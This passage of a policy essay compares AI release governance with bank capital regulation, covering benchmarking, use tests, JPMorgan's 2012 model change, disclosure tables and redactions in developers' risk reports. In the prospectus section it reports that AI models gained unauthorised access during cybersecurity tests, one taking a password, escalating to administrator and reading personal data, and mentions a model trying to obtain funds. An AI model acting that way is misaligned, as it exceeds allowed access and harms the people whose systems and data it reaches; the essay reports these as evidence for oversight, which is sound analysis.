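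AI has no such record of catastrophes, but a regulator could give the Wren dossier to people who don't profit from a low answer, such as government testers and academic security researchers. If most of them answered about 0.1, the regulator would learn that developers as a group were more optimistic than outsiders. It still wouldn't know who was right, because developers may have seen evidence that outsiders haven't. The regulator could also add a question whose answer it can soon check, such as how many of 1,000 attempts by a hired team will get past a particular filter.

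Comparing risk judgments can make them worse. Plosser and Santos warn that if regulators formally compare banks, a bank may report what it thinks other banks believe instead of its own view. They liken this to John Maynard Keynes's example of a newspaper competition in which readers win by choosing the faces that other readers will find prettiest.

In the example, D and E could avoid awkward questions next year by both answering 0.02. The average of the five answers would then fall from about 0.030 to 0.022, further from the truth, because D would lower its answer by more than E would raise its own. D would probably also be more eager to change its answer, since a high estimate may bring expensive obligations.

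Article 78 of the EU's 2013 banking directive, *Supervisory benchmarking of internal approaches for calculating own funds requirements*, requires supervisors to investigate banks that differ greatly from their peers, but forbids them to correct a bank in a way that creates preferred methods or causes "herd behaviour". The Basel Committee likewise warned that banks should not come to see benchmarks as safe harbours. It also wanted to keep some variety, because banks that all use the same model may all react in the same way and make a crisis worse. Similarly, AI developers that all used the same method to assess risk would all miss any danger that the method failed to detect.

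Sealed answers prevent developers from copying one another within a round. Using a new dossier each time would make last year's median a less useful guide. Most importantly, the regulator should question developers about their evidence and not penalise them for answers far from the median. It should also question some developers whose answers are near the median, or the median will become the safest answer to give.

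### Sharing estimates between competitors

Developers can't freely exchange all this information themselves, because American and European competition law restricts agreements between rivals and can make it illegal to share commercially sensitive plans. A risk estimate for an unreleased model might reveal what the model can do and when it will go on sale. If five developers agreed among themselves not to release models above a certain level of risk, a court might treat that as an agreement to hold back products.

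Assessing an imagined model reveals much less. The developers also wouldn't need to talk to one another if a regulator collected the answers, as bank supervisors do. American competition authorities once issued guidance on how to run surveys of prices and wages in health care safely. Under their guidance, a third party collected the data, the data were more than three months old, and each published figure combined data from at least five firms, none of which contributed more than a quarter of it. The authorities withdrew the guidance in 2023, so following it no longer guarantees protection, but it is still a reasonable guide.

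With only five developers, readers may easily work out who gave each anonymous answer. They might guess, for example, that the lowest risk estimate came from the company with the most relaxed public statements. The regulator could publish the range and median for each question and keep the individual answers and explanations confidential. A law that required the exercise and specified what the regulator could publish would protect developers better than a voluntary arrangement.

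## Making the assessment govern the release decision

A regulator can check a firm's risk estimate and compare it with other firms' estimates without learning whether the firm acts on it. A bank might report one set of figures to its supervisor while its loan officers use another. To prevent this, the Basel rules include a use test, which lets a bank base its capital requirement on its own estimates only if it also uses them to run its business.

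### One estimate for capital and lending

Under the rules published by the BIS, a bank's default and loss estimates must "play an essential role" in approving loans, managing risk, dividing capital among its businesses and governing the bank. Estimates that a bank produces only to qualify to use internal models "are not acceptable".

The Basel Committee calls banks' internal models of lending "internal ratings-based" (IRB) models, and its paper *The IRB Use Test* (2006) explains the reasoning. A bank that uses an estimate only to calculate its capital has a reason to keep the estimate low and little reason to keep it accurate. If the bank also uses the estimate to price loans, it loses money when the estimate is too low.

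A bank lends $1 million to a company whose true probability of default is 1%, and it would lose 45% of the loan in a default. If the bank estimates the probability at 0.5%, it needs about $18,200 less capital. If capital costs ten percentage points a year more than borrowed money, the bank saves about $1,820 a year. But if it also used 0.5% to set the interest rate, it would undercharge for expected defaults by $2,250 a year, more than it saved. A bank that reported 0.5% but used 1% to set the interest rate would keep the whole saving.

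Supervisors look for a bank's risk estimates in its plans and internal reports, and can check whether the estimates affect loan approvals, interest rates, lending limits and staff pay. They also expect to find employees disputing the estimates, since people rarely argue about a number that doesn't affect their work. It is a bad sign if the bank uses worse data for the supervisor's figures than for its own. Someone who doesn't directly gain from a loan must assign or approve the borrower's rating.

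Banks have honest reasons to use different numbers for different purposes. The capital formula uses the chance of default within a year, but a bank pricing a five-year loan needs the chance over five years. If the yearly chance stays at 0.5%, the five-year chance is 1 − 0.995⁵, or about 2.5%. The Committee first drafted detailed requirements, then settled for the general principle that a bank may use different figures if it documents the differences and shows that they are reasonable. The BIS restated this principle in January 2026. If an inspector found the bank pricing that loan with a five-year figure of 4.9%, which implies about 1% a year, the bank would have to explain the gap. It might be able to, because safe borrowers often become riskier over time.

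The use test hasn't been enough to make banks estimate risk honestly. The German banks had to use their models internally before supervisors approved them, but still underestimated defaults and apparently charged borrowers for risk that the banks didn't report.

### JPMorgan's new risk model

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The traders responsible worked in London for the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the Senate subcommittee that investigated the loss, described it to regulators in *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules* (Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2013), a letter supporting stricter rules on bank capital.

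In late 2011 the bank's management told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets. The traders estimated that doing this by selling positions would cost $400 million to $516 million. That December, the office's head of trading proposed to get most of the reduction by changing three models. This would lower risk-weighted assets by an estimated $7 billion, compared with $2 billion from changing the positions.

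One of the three was the value-at-risk model. Months earlier, the head of trading had asked an analyst for a version that gave lower results. A new version was defensible, because losses should exceed a 95% value-at-risk on about one day in twenty, and by the analyst's account the bank had gone a whole year without such a loss. If each day were independent, an accurate model would produce a year like that less than once in 300,000 years. The old model was probably too cautious about the bank's past positions, but the office was about to take much larger ones.

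In January 2012 the office exceeded its own value-at-risk limit and the bank-wide limit four days in a row. It hurried the new model through internal approval instead of reducing its positions, and told managers to expect a value-at-risk figure 44% lower. The bank's reviewers approved the model with questions still unanswered. On its first day, the new model halved the office's reported value-at-risk, which put the office and the bank well within their limits again.

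The positions were as risky as before, but the traders could now add to them. From January to March the face value of the portfolio's contracts grew from $51 billion to $157 billion. Under the old model the portfolio would have exceeded the limits again. In May the bank concluded that the new model understated the risk and returned to the old one. Staff had been entering trading data for the new model into spreadsheets by hand, and the formulas contained errors.

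Another model had produced a useful warning. At the end of February, a measure that the bank calculated for its capital requirement put the office's possible loss in a very bad year at $6.3 billion. A senior risk manager dismissed the result as "garbage". The bank didn't use this measure in its daily risk management, so the people running the portfolio could ignore it. The estimate was close to the actual loss. One match doesn't prove that the measure was accurate, but a use test should reveal when a bank calculates capital with a measure that it doesn't use to manage risk.

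The problem with the new value-at-risk model is harder to catch with a use test, because the bank did use the model. Traders worked within its limits, and the bank reported its results to investors. But the office had changed the model so that it could keep its positions. An inspector would have had to ask when the model changed and who had wanted the change. A supervisor could also require a bank to calculate value-at-risk with both the old and new models for six months after any change, and apply the limit to the higher figure.

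The bank's reviewers had little power to stop any of this. Its main supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, later found that the bank was using 40 value-at-risk models the reviewers had rejected. The bank's investment office had also run its earlier model for several years without the required internal approval, because the model's developers never supplied the documents. The reviewers hadn't told senior management.

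### Inspecting a release decision

In a use test for AI, an inspector would examine how a developer decided to release a model or let its own staff use it.

| Question | Records to examine | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer finish the assessment before it decided? | Dated drafts, launch plans, promises to customers | The company had already announced the launch date |
| Could anyone say no? | Written decisions, objections and how managers answered them | The reviewer reports to the person in charge of the launch |
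| Did the assessment change anything? | Release plans and safety budgets from before and after | Every model went out as first planned |
| Did the thresholds move? | Dated versions of the framework, early test results | The company raised a threshold after seeing those results |

None of these signs is conclusive. If each assessment had a 20% chance of requiring a change, ten in a row would still require none about 11% of the time. Engineers who know what an assessment will require may also build the safeguards early, so the inspector needs the early plans and budgets to recognize when the framework is working even though the final report changes nothing.

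An inspector could compare drafts of the assessment for signs of pressure on the assessors. Suppose ten risk ratings changed between the first draft and the final report. If upward and downward changes were equally likely, nine or more would go down only about 1% of the time. Developers sometimes add safeguards between drafts, which justifies a lower rating, so the inspector would have to exclude those cases.

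Like banks, developers may have good reasons to use different figures for different purposes. Engineers designing a safeguard should plan for a bad case, while a forecast of the next model's abilities should be a best guess. Anthropic's two statements in November about its research threshold could both be true, but a developer that makes such statements should have to explain in writing how they are consistent.

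The timing of a change to a safety standard matters even when the change is sensible. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025, removed the requirement to protect against sophisticated insiders from the security standard for more dangerous models. Eight days later the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model it held to that standard. Few companies could reliably stop such insiders, so the old standard may have been unrealistic. A regulator could let developers change thresholds freely for future models, but require them to publish assessment results under both the old and new versions for any model already in testing.

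### Findings and responses

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examines whether developers act on what outside evaluators find. Its researchers collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. They classed 211 as possible safety hazards in an identifiable model or company. Of the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk, 154, or 86%, had no specific and proportionate public response. They counted measures such as a new safeguard or an access restriction that the company publicly attributed to the finding.

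This probably overstates how often companies did nothing, because a company can fix a fault quietly or in its next model without crediting the evaluator, and the study can't show how often that happens. After an ECB inspection, a bank has deadlines for its repairs, so the supervisor can tell which faults remain, but outsiders have no such record for AI. Governments weren't much more responsive. The study found some use of the evidence in policy for 40 of the 211 hazards, and binding action in only one case.

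*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* starts from the same problem, that finding a risk is different from acting on it. Mehta proposes sending reports of dangerous findings to a government coordinator, who would pass each one to a group of specialists with responses agreed in advance, such as isolating a model from the network. The scheme would begin as a voluntary pilot because neither of the American agencies Mehta has in mind can currently demand such reports.

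Developers' own assessments have sometimes changed a release. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people make biological or similar weapons, so it released the model with stronger filters and security. In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release of an open model to allow more safety tests, explaining that the company could not take the parameters back once they were out. OpenAI released the model on 5 August.

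Both companies gave something up, but extra filters and a few weeks' delay are much smaller sacrifices than abandoning a model. Anthropic's November pause on general releases is a larger step, but no formula in its policy required it, so an inspector would want to know which findings led to it. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 are weaker evidence that a developer's own assessment governs its releases, because OpenAI agreed to them under government pressure.

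In 2024, however, people familiar with OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o told the Washington Post that the company had squeezed its safety tests into about a week and had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners. Dated records of the tests and the release decision could have settled much of that dispute.

### From pause commitments to roadmaps

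Anthropic's original policy tied the release decision more closely to the assessment than its present policy does. The company had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models became more capable faster than it could add the necessary protections, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 2.2 still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

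Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, replaced this with a safety roadmap and regular risk reports. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call it the policy's most significant update so far. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objects that the company used to have firm barriers and now relies on arguments that seem reasonable to itself. Mowshowitz still prefers changing the old promise openly to breaking it silently or rewriting it just before a release.

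*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by the employee who led the rewrite, gives Anthropic's side. It says the policy had always warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones, although readers could easily have seen the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast". It also says some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. That is a fair concern, because a company can waste effort on a safeguard that it promised years earlier and no longer thinks important. But outsiders have little reason to rely on a promise that a company can drop when it becomes burdensome.

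A roadmap can make a company do useful work without affecting any release. In April, Anthropic reported that it had met two of its roadmap goals by launching ambitious research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. A model could be too dangerous to release whether or not the company met either goal. That month, Anthropic also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve outside reviewers for risk reports. The change may make the reviews more independent, but it doesn't let the trust stop a release.

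### When a rival has weaker safeguards

Other developers have left themselves similar room to relax their commitments. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind also says in its framework that whether it adopts the measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, includes "the broader risk landscape" among the factors for judging whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable.

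The argument for these clauses is strongest for misuse, since filters prevent little harm if criminals can get the same help from a rival's model. It is much weaker for models that might act on harmful aims of their own, because each company's models are a separate source of danger. Suppose four developers each have an independent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe this way, 0.2% with strong safeguards and 1% without them.

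| Developers with strong safeguards | Yearly chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Four | 0.8% |
| Three | 1.6% |
| None | 3.9% |

If one developer drops its safeguards and the others follow, the total risk more than doubles again, and each of the followers could truthfully say that a rival had moved first. A bank can't lower its capital just because a competitor has too little, and an AI regulator could similarly restrict clauses that let developers relax their safeguards when a rival does. It could limit these clauses to misuse risks and require its own approval before a developer uses one.

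### What a breach costs

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes. The penalty for a violation is up to $1 million, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The developer may change its framework but must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act sets maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

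These sums are small beside the decisions they are supposed to influence. Heron's developer saves $600 million a year by being in Tier 2 instead of Tier 3, so $1 million is less than fifteen hours of savings. A court could find several violations, and the publicity might hurt more than the fine. But American and British authorities fined JPMorgan about $1 billion over its trading losses. The EU's maximum fine for AI developers is closer to that scale. It is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which would be $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue. However, that fine is for breaching the AI Act, so the Commission would have to show that the developer had also failed in a legal duty by ignoring its own framework.

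A better penalty might be to return the model to its default tier, as in Heron's case, until the developer shows that it is following its framework again. The penalty would then increase with the value of the safeguards the developer had avoided.

Enforcing whatever a developer writes also gives the developer a reason to promise less. A company can avoid almost any violation by promising only to weigh risks and benefits, rather than to pause at a certain test score. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The timing suggests a connection, but the employee who led the rewrite of its framework had been pushing for it for about a year, since well before the bill became law. Legislators could reduce the problem by specifying what a framework must contain, including who can stop a release and which measurable results would require stopping it.

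### Auditors and whistleblowers

To prove a breach, someone has to know how the company made its decision. Internal auditors can provide this information because they can see records that the company would not publish. Basel rules require them to review a bank's rating system at least once a year. The European Code of Practice requires signatories to make someone responsible for assuring the board that the company is managing its risks properly, but leaves open whether the role belongs to an internal audit department.

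*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes audits of a model, of the systems around it, and of the company's decisions. Audits of decisions cover release gates, the routes by which staff raise concerns, and managers' power to override a refusal. They are the cheapest of the three and interfere least with releases, because auditors need relatively little specialised AI knowledge. Yet Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking whether developers complied with their own safety frameworks. They cite a major release about every 110 days, so a yearly audit would cover about three releases at once, after the decisions had been made. Auditors could instead check the most important release decisions as they happen and review the rest each year.

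Auditors need to be able to bypass the managers they criticise. At JPMorgan, reviewers who rejected models could not make the bank stop using them. An AI developer's auditors should report to the board and be able to tell the regulator when managers override a rejection. The company still pays the auditors, so the regulator should sometimes repeat their checks.

Whistleblowers can explain what the records leave out. When a JPMorgan analyst emailed colleagues a plan for "optimizing regulatory capital", several told him by phone not to put such proposals in writing. Investigators learned of this because the bank had recorded the calls. An AI developer's staff could learn the same caution, and few of their conversations are recorded.

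SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to whoever used it. Other staff, such as an engineer who sees that managers set the launch date before the tests were run, must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking but not reports of dangers that break no law.

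Employees can also lose a lot by speaking out. OpenAI used to ask departing staff to sign agreements under which they could forfeit valuable shares for criticising the company, and dropped the practice in May 2024 after it became public. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. A similar share of SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation would be at most $300,000, which may be far less than what an employee's shares in the company are worth.

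## Publishing risk assessments

Pillar 3 of the Basel rules relies on investors to put pressure on banks, in addition to the legal pressure of fines and audits. Banks publish standard tables, investors use them to compare banks, riskier banks pay more for funding, and managers reduce risk to lower that cost. AI developers now publish far longer documents about their risks, but it is less clear who would act on them.

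### A table that compares two sets of figures

The Basel Committee's *Comparison of modelled and standardised RWA* (RWA means risk-weighted assets) sets out two tables for banks that use internal models. One covers every kind of risk and comes out quarterly. The other covers lending in more detail and comes out twice a year. The bank in the opening example, which puts its company borrowers' probability of default at 0.5%, would fill in the lending table like this:

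| Loans to | Modelled RWA | Same loans under the standardised approach | Total RWA the bank reports | Total if everything were standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | None | None | $0 | $0 |
| Other banks | None | None | $50m | $50m |
| Companies | $313m | $450m | $313m | $450m |
| Total | $313m | $450m | $363m | $500m |

The first two columns cover only the loans the bank models, so they isolate the effect of the model, which cuts the figure for company loans by 30%. The last two columns cover all the loans, so investors can work out the bank's capital ratio with or without the model.

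The bank must also explain the main reasons for the difference, and the Committee asks it to be specific. If the bank says its borrowers are unusually safe, investors can look at another Pillar 3 table, which compares banks' default estimates with actual defaults. If a rival's model cut the figure for company loans by 50%, investors would know to ask about those loans, but they wouldn't know which bank was wrong.

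### How investors and managers responded

For years these disclosures were hard to compare. Requirements differed between countries, and banks could largely choose their own format until the Basel Committee introduced fixed tables in 2015. In surveys by Barclays around 2012, many investors said they had little trust in the risk weights that banks reported. The Committee's benchmarking exercises the following year gave good reason for that distrust.

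The evidence on prices is mixed. Most European banks published their Pillar 3 reports once a year, after their annual reports, and share prices didn't react. Bond prices at the world's most important banks didn't react to Pillar 3 reports either. Investors may have already learned the news from other sources. Australian banks published every quarter, and their share prices rose when the reports showed more capital and fell when they showed worse loan quality. But investors there ignored changes in risk-weighted assets, the figure that depended most on banks' models, and looked at total credit exposure instead.

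Investors seem to take more notice of a supervisor's judgment. *Bank transparency and market efficiency* examines the extra capital that euro-area supervisors require of individual banks under Pillar 2. Banks that supervisors considered riskier paid more for their funding, but only if they disclosed the requirement. The study assumes that funding costs at both groups of banks would otherwise have followed similar trends. In 2009, American supervisors published stress-test results for 19 large banks. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York later found that investors had already worked out which banks were short of capital, but not by how much.

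There is less evidence that managers respond. Beverly Hirtle, also of the New York Fed, explains that investors must be able to influence a bank's managers as well as monitor the bank. She found that American banks that disclosed more about their trading risks earned better returns for the risk they took, though well-run banks may simply disclose more. Robert Bliss and Mark Flannery had earlier found no evidence that managers changed what their banks owned after investors began to demand a different return on the banks' bonds. In theory, stricter disclosure rules can make banks safer. They do so in the model in *The Impact of Pillar 3 Disclosure Requirements on Bank Safety* (Vauhkonen, 2011), where banks compete and a bank's chance of success depends on how well it measures risk.

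A small increase in the interest a bank pays could remove its gain from understating risk. If the example bank reports a 0.5% probability of default when the true figure is 1%, its minimum capital falls by $8.1 million, which saves it about $810,000 a year if capital costs ten percentage points more than borrowed money. If half of its $950 million of borrowing comes from lenders who could lose money, they would cancel the saving by charging 0.17 percentage points more. But they would have to know that the estimate was too low, and they can't learn that from the table.

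Lenders can also react too late and all at once. By autumn 2022 Silicon Valley Bank's published accounts showed unrealised losses on its bonds about as large as its capital. Most depositors stayed until March 2023, when they withdrew $42 billion in a day and the bank failed.

### Who could act on an AI risk report

Most of what the public knows about AI's risks comes from AI companies, as Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Six kinds of reader might use that information.

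| Reader | What they could do | Whether a catastrophe would hurt them |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Sell their shares or demand a higher return | They lose at most their stake in the developer, plus any losses on other investments |
| Business customers | Move to another developer | Mostly as members of the public, though they bear the cost of everyday faults |
| Insurers | Refuse cover or charge more | Only up to the cover they sold |
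| Staff | Object, resign or report a breach | As members of the public, and through their jobs and shares |
| Outside researchers | Find mistakes and publish them | As members of the public |
| Legislators | Question executives and change the law | Through the people they represent |

Customers can respond fastest. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, notes that Anthropic's customers can cut their usage relatively quickly. But they would mostly do so because of faults that hurt them rather than weak protection against biological weapons.

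Insurers would read risk reports more closely if they had to price the risks. Carpenter (2026) points out in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Insurers would then have to estimate those losses even if they refused to cover them.

A developer's staff often know more than its published risk assessment contains, so it is mainly useful to them as a public statement they can compare with what they see at work. Outside researchers can judge the methods, but their only power over the developer is to embarrass it.

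Legislators have the best combination of power and motive, and they have started to ask questions. METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee in September that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have actually done (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office asked how an Anthropic model had tried to obtain funds and how close it came to succeeding, questions the company had not fully answered. A single member of Congress can't compel a reply, but a committee with subpoena power can.

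### What a stock-market listing adds

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and Associated Press' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company* (2026) describes the listing as the biggest public share offering ever. The prospectus, the document a company must give investors before selling them shares, has about 69,800 words on risk, compared with the 15,600 that Mills reports for Meta's. Anthropic's prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and discloses that four models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model found a password, used it to become an administrator, collected more credentials and read someone's personal information.

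Securities law gives these statements more force than a voluntary report. Investors who lose money can sue over a prospectus that misstates or leaves out something important, usually without having to prove that the company meant to mislead them. A listed company must also keep reporting. Anthropic's November statement that it had met its threshold for faster research became public through its disclosures to investors.

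But "important" here means important to an investor. According to Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, the prospectus presents harms as possible costs to Anthropic, not in terms of their effects on the people harmed. Chakravorti wants the company to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", on the harm its products could do to everyone else. This would include, for example, who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. Anthropic already has some obligation to report on this because it is a public benefit corporation, which must legally balance shareholders' interests with the public's. However, Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", which gives any developer a reason to publish less about risk.

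Mills calls the filing unusually candid. Mowshowitz thinks it plays down the danger, because it mentions existential risk only briefly despite being very long, and treats controlling AI as an ordinary business problem.

Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports the market's response. The jump doesn't prove that investors ignored the warnings, since the prospectus had been public for weeks and the company may have set the price low. But share prices are a poor measure of catastrophic risk. If investors learned that the chance of a catastrophe that would wipe out the company was 1% instead of 0.1%, the shares should lose only about 0.9% of their value, less than many shares move in an ordinary day. A pension fund that owns shares in the whole economy would have more to lose but little say over Anthropic, because by Mowshowitz's account a special class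 of share lets the founders largely keep control.

### Long reports with missing evidence

Anthropic's August risk report has 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic's February risk report had more than 100 pages, and a separate February report on sabotage by one model had 53, according to SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026). The length has some value. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, was sceptical of these reports at first but now thinks they reveal a lot that Anthropic did not have to disclose, some of it alarming.

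Published risk assessments are still hard to compare. Readers of the August report disagreed about how many categories of danger it covers. SiliconANGLE described two, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* counted three, and the cybersecurity blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* counted four, treating known and new weapons separately. Only the part of the report on misalignment sets out a formal model of the risk. No other developer has to use the same categories, so an investor or legislator who wanted to compare two companies would have to build their own comparison table.

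Redactions are a bigger problem. In its sabotage report, Anthropic removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". Anthropic itself judged how large that benefit was. Outside reviewers saw some of the removed text. For example, METR (2026) read five of the redacted passages and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

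The effect of redactions depends on the subject. METR wrote in its report on misalignment risk at four developers that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. Anthropic's redactions to METR's November assessment removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table for that assessment showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

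*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report and shows what readers of the public one can miss. The public version said AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two, described it as more likely too high than too low, and said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public sentence was consistent with the central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to Anthropic's warning threshold.

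In its review of Anthropic's August report, the company's own model, Claude, criticized the complete redaction of an incident that was among the most informative about the alignment of Anthropic's models, according to The Next Web. Claude wrote that Anthropic could have published a more abstract account, and Anthropic called the criticisms fair.

### Reasons for secrecy

Some secrecy protects the public. A detailed account of how testers got past a biological-weapons filter would help others do the same. Published test questions can also end up in the text that developers use to train their models, which makes the test results unreliable.

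Commercial secrecy is harder to judge. Anthropic told METR that it was removing information that could accelerate other developers. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, gave the same reason, while accepting that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Withholding this information would protect Anthropic's lead, but it could also protect everyone else if a less careful developer would otherwise catch up. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason contributed, because they can't see what Anthropic removed.

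Cotra makes the best case for publishing more. Cotra thinks the field can't write good safety standards yet because it lacks a shared understanding of the current risk and of what companies are doing about it. Independent evaluators should therefore publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can, so that readers can form their own view.

Cotra expects publication to have three benefits. Developers would learn which safeguards work elsewhere in enough detail to copy them. They rarely can now, because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult. Scientists outside the companies, who gain much less than the companies do from moving fast, could help set standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a developer to hire a friendly one.

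The third benefit matters most for a system built on outside review. If METR published only "the risk is low", nobody could tell whether its investigation was careful or lazy. Cotra works at METR and deserves credit for making an argument that would expose it to more criticism. Cotra accepts some limits on disclosure. METR's investigation of a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face included an appendix on its methods but not the prompts or code it used.

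The first benefit carries a risk, because developers who can copy each other's safeguards from published evidence may also copy their shortcuts to more capable models. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a proposal by the AI Futures Project to let everyone see almost anything an AI researcher can see. To address the risk, the United States and China would jointly regulate frontier AI and could agree to ban research that looked dangerous. Without such an agreement, it makes sense to publish evidence about safeguards more freely than evidence about how to speed up research.

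### A standard table for AI

A regulator could require every large developer to publish a standard table each quarter, at the front of its longer report. Where it makes sense, the developer would fill in the table separately for each danger.

| Item | What the developer reports | Safe to publish? |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers | The default tier, the developer's own assessment and the tier applied | Yes |
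| Risk estimate | A number with a range, the previous figure and the reason for any change | Yes |
| Test scores | The score, attempts allowed, tools, and whether safeguards were off | Yes, but not the questions |
| Internal use | When staff first used each model, how many use it, and what it may do without approval | After three months |
| Research speed | How much AI accelerates the developer's research, with a range | Yes, but not the methods |
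| Safeguard coverage | The share of conversations that each filter should have covered and did | Yes, once the developer has closed any gap |
| Resistance to attack | The share of expert attacks that got through, and the hours spent attacking | Rounded figures only |
| Incidents | The number at each level of severity, and how many records the developer searched | Yes, without details that identify victims or help attackers |
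| Past forecasts | The last report's forecasts beside the results | Yes |
| Outside review | Who reviewed the report, what they could see, and which recommendations the developer rejected | Yes |
| Redactions | The reason for each, and whether reviewers thought it mattered | Yes |

The regulator and the outside reviewers would get the full version of every item immediately. This speed matters most for internal use, because a developer could build and start using another model within three months.

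In August, the safeguard row would have shown Anthropic's 133 million unfiltered contractor conversations, and the research row would have read "just under 2, possibly above 2". Neither entry would have helped anyone build a weapon or a better model. The incident row includes the number of records searched because developers that search more thoroughly find more incidents.

The risk estimate would be the least reliable row, because nobody has a sound method for producing it. A developer might also pick whichever figure in its range would look best in a lawsuit. Readers should give more weight to the rows that contain counts, such as safeguard coverage and incidents. The regulator should expect to change the table as researchers find better measures, and could keep each old row for a year after adding its replacement so that a developer's figures remain comparable over time.

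The European evidence on funding costs suggests that published assessments should include the regulator's judgment alongside the developer's, with any extra safeguards the regulator has demanded and its reasons for them. Investors and customers who can't evaluate a biology trial could at least see when the regulator had evaluated it and was not convinced.

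## The influence of large firms on the rules

Regulators decide what a standard table contains, how high to set a floor and whose assessments to accept. They usually decide after long discussions with the firms they regulate, because those firms know the most about the subject. The largest banks had asked for years to model their own lending risk before the Basel Committee allowed it.

### How banks won their own credit models

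By the late 1990s the fixed weights of 1988 had few defenders. They favoured riskier borrowers and let banks lower their capital requirements by packaging loans into securities and moving them off their books. Lall (2012), in *From failure to failure*, traces what happened next through Committee documents, press reports and interviews. In November 1997 the Institute of International Finance (IIF), a Washington lobby for large American and European banks, began pressing regulators to recognise banks' own risk measures. It argued that these measures, unlike the official weights, followed actual risk.

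Regulators were sceptical at first. At a conference in September 1998, economists from the Bank of England described "significant hurdles" to using banks' ratings. Two Federal Reserve economists found that the rating systems of large American banks were less advanced than people had assumed. The Committee's first consultation paper, in 1999, had only a few paragraphs on internal models and proposed using outside credit ratings instead.

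The IIF published a report in February 2000 on how robust the banks' models were, and lobbied Committee members in private. According to Lall, by the middle of that year every member had come to agree with the IIF, and a working group was developing the new approach with it. The second consultation paper, published in 2001, described the approach in detail.

By the time small banks noticed, the modelling approach was "already set in stone", a vice-president of an American community bankers' association recalled. The central banks of India and China complained that the rules suited large banks in rich countries. When five developing countries objected at a private meeting in Cape Town in 2002, the Committee's chairman accused them of trying to "derail the whole process".

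Lall's explanation is that whoever reaches the regulators first shapes the proposal, and everyone then invests in it until it is too hard to change. The Institute of International Finance (IIF) got there first because it knew the Basel Committee's plans. A former chairman of the Committee had co-founded the IIF, and its managing director was a close friend of the chairman who oversaw most of the work on Basel II. Lall adds that early access decides the outcome only if nobody has to ratify the result. A legislature that can reject an agreement gives latecomers another chance to influence it, but few legislators could follow a dispute about capital formulas.

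Something similar had already happened with trading risk. In 1993 the Basel Committee proposed a standard capital charge, and the Institute of International Finance (IIF) objected that the proposal took no account of the best models. In April 1995, soon after the Committee and the IIF began informal talks, the Committee accepted value-at-risk models, although banks in its own test had calculated quite different capital requirements for the same portfolio.

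### Impact studies with the banks' own figures

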